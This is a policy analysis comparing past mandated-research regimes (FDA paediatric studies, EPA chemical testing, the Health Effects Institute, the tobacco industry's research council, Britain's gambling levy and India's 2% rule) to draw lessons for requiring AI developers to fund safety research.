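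The FDA can send a company a public letter only after the company misses the final deadline for a required pediatric study, though the agency often knows about the delay long before then. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) examined 137 studies of drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them, and the FDA sent letters about nine. Companies later finished two of those nine, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

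Studies that companies do finish tend to be useful. Companies must add the results to the drug's label, favourable or not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Pediatric Research* (2011) that every product with completed paediatric studies had a changed label.

However, McGonigle, Naci and their co-authors found that unfavorable findings took longer to reach drug labels. New approvals for use in children appeared on labels after an average of 5.7 years, while findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs were in the second group, and public records don't show why the studies took so long, so this is weak evidence that companies delay unwelcome results. It is still a reason to set deadlines for publication as well as for research.

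In February 2026 Congress allowed fines and criminal penalties for overdue paediatric studies, but only if the company failed to show due diligence. The FDA still can't withdraw a drug's approval over a missing study. Generic drugs are exempt from the requirement, so Karst, who writes about drug law, suggests that a company might avoid it by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product, giving up the original approval and continuing to sell the drug. Karst knows of no company that has done this. It would resemble an AI developer moving research to a partner the law doesn't cover, since in both cases the activity continues under a different legal category.

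### What drug companies study when they can choose

Drug companies also do a great deal of research that no regulator asks for. In *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) looked at 37 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 without requiring or agreeing on any new clinical studies. They found that the companies later sponsored 600 trials, covering 31 of the drugs.

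Only 12% of the trials were solely about the drug's FDA-approved use in the approved patients, and 14 of the 37 drugs had no such trial. Another 60.5% of the trials tested the drug against new diseases, which could open new markets. The trials tended to be small, with a median of 44 participants, and 63.5% had no comparison group.

Research on new diseases can save lives, and the FDA may have asked for nothing because it had few doubts about these drugs. But requiring a certain number of trials would have changed little, because the companies were already doing hundreds. If the FDA wanted better evidence about the approved use, it had to ask for that evidence specifically.

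Publication is uneven as well. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, a study of the research that companies agree to do, identified 29 studies whose results should have been available. Companies had published 14 of them in scientific journals and had made results public in some form for 22.

### Chemicals and pesticides

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test chemicals already on sale. The EPA chooses the chemical and approves the test methods, so companies have little control over the research. The original law required the agency to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary, and then to write a formal rule for each case.

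GAO's *Toxic Substances* reports that by 1991 the EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them. The EPA concluded that three were dangerous but took no regulatory action, because it did not consider the risks significant or unreasonable. It had no established criteria for deciding whether a risk was significant or unreasonable.

The process had not become much faster two decades later. In 2013, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported that finishing a rule took three to five years and that companies then took two to two and a half years to do the tests. The EPA might therefore wait five to seven and a half years for results. Since 2009 it had required tests of 34 chemicals. GAO had found in 2005 that companies generally did not voluntarily test new chemicals before submitting them for review, so the EPA often had to predict toxicity from similar molecules.

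The contrast with paediatric studies comes largely from the default rule. A company with a new drug must study it in children unless the drug is exempt or the FDA excuses the company, whereas a chemical company had no duty to test until the EPA acted. An AI law that required research only when a regulator ordered it could produce as little research as the 1976 Act did.

Congress partly fixed this in 2016. The EPA can now require testing by direct order when it needs new information for a risk evaluation, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2024) explained. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* links to public dockets containing the agency's orders and the studies it receives, so outsiders can check what it asked for and what it got.

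Pesticide makers face a stronger threat because they can't sell a product without registering it, and the EPA can demand new data whenever it needs them to maintain a registration. But this power has no effect if the agency doesn't use it. By law, the EPA must also have all pesticides tested for effects on hormones, and the EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) found that it had not done so. In 2015 the EPA's own pesticide office had recommended further tests of 17 pesticides for effects on wildlife, and six years later the agency had not acted.

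In December 2024 the EPA settled a legal dispute over the programme and promised several steps to assess the effects on human health. It also launched a website to track its demands for data (EPA, 2025). For an AI mandate, this suggests giving the regulator deadlines too, and letting outsiders sue if it misses them.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the EPA and the motor vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to study the effects of air pollution. The two usually contribute similar amounts, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) reports that the agency awarded the institute $25 million for 2015–2020. If the industry matched that, the institute had roughly $10 million a year from its two main sponsors.

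The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* explains that independent experts, not the sponsors, select, oversee and review the research, while government, industry, universities and community groups help to guide its priorities. The institute publishes reports but takes no position on what governments should do about them. Its board worries that if it did, readers would suspect that later findings were meant to support that position.

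Its best-known project concerned two studies by other researchers. One, from Harvard, followed more than 8,000 people in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The other, by the American Cancer Society, covered more than 550,000 people. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* recounts that the EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles.

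The limits were expensive for industry, and critics wanted to check the data, which included confidential health records. The EPA, industry and Congress all called for a new analysis. The Health Effects Institute arranged for independent researchers to do one with access to all the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. This is a useful precedent for the disputes over redactions at AI companies, because an outside body that both sides trusted could examine confidential evidence in full and report whether the conclusions held up, without publishing the evidence.

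The Health Effects Institute has worked slowly. Six years after its founding, it had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed four, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. It has lasted, though, and published 17 major reports in 2025. Because it is a partnership with no levy to guarantee its income, it depends on sponsors who could stop paying.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

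American cigarette companies founded a research body in 1954 and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It disclosed more than $300 million of research funding over about 40 years, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. That averages about $7.5 million a year. Prices were much lower for most of the period, so the Council probably had more money in real terms than the Health Effects Institute had from its main sponsors in 2015–2020. The industry publicised the total as a sign that it was investing in safety.

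On paper, the Council also had independent scientists on an advisory board. But during the 1970s and 1980s the cigarette companies' lawyers made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations without going through the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) reported from internal documents that these grants went to researchers whose work might help the companies in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of documents from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson and other sources, found that the lawyers' role contrasted sharply with the industry's public account of how it reviewed research.

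The tobacco industry's research topics could look respectable. One special project had a budget of $855,000 to develop ways of measuring how much tobacco smoke people inhale from the air around them. Frontline's *Science to Order* describes it as part of a large programme on second-hand smoke, at a time when the industry maintained that science had not proved such smoke harmful. This work would have counted under a law that named second-hand smoke as a research area, but such a law would not have controlled who did the research, which questions they asked or what the sponsors did with the answers.

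The Council closed under the industry's 1998 settlement with American states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An AI developer could repeat the Council's basic arrangement by giving an independent panel part of its safety budget and keeping a second budget for projects that suited the company. A law that relied on an independent panel would need to give it control over everything that counts towards the requirement.

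### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has put funding for gambling research under public control. Since April 2025, licensed gambling operators have had to pay a levy at rates that vary with the type of gambling. The National Lottery is exempt. The government wanted "increased, trusted and sustainable" funding, according to its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance*.

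A fifth of the UK's gambling levy goes to research. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, most of that share goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, and a small part goes to the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry. The research share for 2025–26 is £22.1 million, which implies a total levy of about £110 million. Half of the levy pays for treatment, and the remaining 30% pays for prevention.

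Ministers decide how to divide the levy, but UKRI and the scientists it funds choose the projects. So far the money has paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships, four policy fellows and a new centre led by four universities, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. UKRI describes the centre as free from industry involvement. It is too early to judge whether this work will reduce harm.

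Even a public funder can face doubts about independence. When UKRI invited applications for partnerships with businesses, campaigners objected that gambling companies might take part. UKRI explained that its definition of a business covered all sectors, not just gambling. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* welcomed the clarification but thought it still allowed researchers to work with industry-funded bodies.

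Like public grants, a levy gives researchers money but not access. Scientists can survey gamblers without an operator's help, but they need its records to see exactly how customers bet. An AI levy would therefore have to come with a duty on developers to provide models, logs and compute.

### India's 2% rule

India offers the best test of a fixed percentage, although its rule concerns social spending rather than research. Under Section 135 of the Companies Act of 2013, large companies must spend 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on approved social activities. At first, companies that spent less could explain why publicly, but India has since added penalties, according to *The Political Economy of India’s Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*. The law sets the amount and a broad list of areas, and each company picks its own projects.

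Dharmapala and Khanna collected detailed spending data for a group of large firms and found that those that had spent less than 2% before the law increased their spending, while those that had spent more than 2% reduced it. They call the reduction "presumably unintended". India shows that the pattern in the earlier example, where four AI developers all settle at a 5% floor, can happen in practice.

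The Indian School of Business's *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc’s Voluntary Philanthropy* suggests that generous companies may have cut back because their spending no longer made them stand out to investors and customers once every large company had to spend. They may also have run out of worthwhile projects or found the new paperwork too costly. The first explanation seems the most relevant to AI, because a reputation for safety helps some developers recruit staff and win business customers.

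Other companies avoided the rule altogether. It covers any company with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees, or with a large enough turnover or net worth. Some firms close to the profit threshold reported profits just below it, according to a study described in India Water Portal's *Innovation in the face of CSR compliance*. Frontier developers are usually too far above the proposed thresholds to do the same, but a smaller company approaching one might delay a training run or shift some revenue to stay below it.

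India's experience is a reason to start an AI floor above what the leading company already spends, because only companies above the floor can cut their spending down to it. The 5% floor discussed earlier would probably leave Anthropic no room to cut, but a developer that already spends 10% might reduce its spending.

Basing the requirement on past figures, as India does with profits, would also work poorly for AI. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 2% of its average compute over the previous three years would be only about 0.4% of its current-year compute.

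### Whether the amount or the control mattered more

The table summarises who made the main decisions in each case.

| Case | Amount | Areas | Methods | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug studies | No fixed sum; FDA orders particular studies | Congress and FDA | Company, with FDA review | Company; paediatric results go on the label | 55% of paediatric studies due by 2024 completed |
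| Chemical tests | No fixed sum; EPA orders particular tests | EPA | EPA | Public dockets since 2016 | Results for 22 chemicals by 1991 |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, by agreement | Institute, with outside advice | Independent experts | Institute | Disputed findings checked and largely confirmed |
| Gambling levy | Government | Mainly UKRI | Funded scientists | Funded scientists | Too early to tell |
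| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | Companies and their lawyers, for special projects | Favoured scientists, for special projects | Scientists; industry publicised selected results | Research used to defend smoking |
| India's 2% rule | Parliament | Companies, from an official list | Companies | Companies report their spending | Spending moved towards 2% from above and below |

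Comparing the two research institutes gives the clearest reason to think that control over the research mattered more than the amount. Both had broadly similar funding and outside scientists, but one produced evidence that regulators and industry could both use, while the other helped companies dispute evidence that smoking was harmful. The drug trials also suggest this, since companies that chose their own questions ran 600 trials and devoted few of them to the approved use.

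The two institutes differed in other ways, though. Vehicle makers could respond to unfavorable findings by building cleaner engines, but cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell, so honest research threatened their whole business. AI developers are probably more like the vehicle makers when research reveals a fault they can fix. If research suggested that nobody could yet control the next generation of models, they would be closer to the cigarette companies.

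Taking control away from companies is not enough either. The EPA had nearly complete control over chemical testing and got very few tests. The amount of testing depended on how easily the agency could act and whether it did. In the drug cases, the FDA chose sensible questions, but companies answered many of them years late because they faced little consequence for delay.

In India, a required percentage raised spending by companies that started below it. A mandate that only sets a percentage would therefore probably increase activity, but nothing in these cases suggests that the activity would address the most important risks. If legislators can negotiate only one part of an AI mandate, they should accept a smaller required amount in return for outside control of some of the research questions and a duty to publish. They should avoid trading away deadlines and penalties for these terms, because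 deadlines and penalties had a large effect of their own.

This conclusion rests on a few cases that were not chosen at random. Famous successes and scandals are easier to find than research programmes with no notable results.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than any of these industries. Required paediatric studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average. A study of that length that began when OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023, would end in late 2028, long after GPT-4 had become obsolete. But AI researchers rarely need to recruit patients or wait for diseases to develop. The nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's April demonstration did 800 hours of research in total, less than four days each. An AI mandate could therefore set deadlines in months, but it would not work if the regulator needed three to five years to write each rule.

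There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than the 402 companies with open studies that the FDA was dealing with in 2024. A regulator overseeing ten companies can follow each one closely, but a joint institute with so few sponsors would depend heavily on each of them. In 1986, 24 manufacturers helped pay for the Health Effects Institute. If they covered half its budget in equal shares, one withdrawal would have cost it about 2% of its income. If five AI developers did the same for a joint institute, one withdrawal would cost it 10%, and the other four could more easily make demands together. With a compulsory levy, developers could not threaten to withdraw their funding.

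Independent experts are also scarcer in AI. University scientists could study air pollution without a vehicle maker's permission, and many had done so before the institute existed. The companies whose AI models need study have much of the expertise and control nearly all the access.

Other industries can usually agree on what counts as harm. Researchers can count deaths in a polluted city, and a trial can show whether a drug lowers a child's blood pressure. Even so, the EPA could not say when a dangerous chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Nobody has a settled measure of whether an AI model is safe, so a developer could finish every required study on time without the regulator knowing whether the danger had fallen. Completion rates, the main evidence on drug studies, would be less informative about an AI mandate.

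Finally, safety research in AI may improve the product itself, as in the earlier example of the interpretability team that found a way to speed up training. Drug companies also gain from trials on new diseases, but a trial doesn't make the drug stronger, and learning how exhaust fumes damage the lungs doesn't make an engine more powerful. An independent institute would have less reason than a developer to pass off work that improves the product as safety research, but its scientists could still discover such an improvement by accident.
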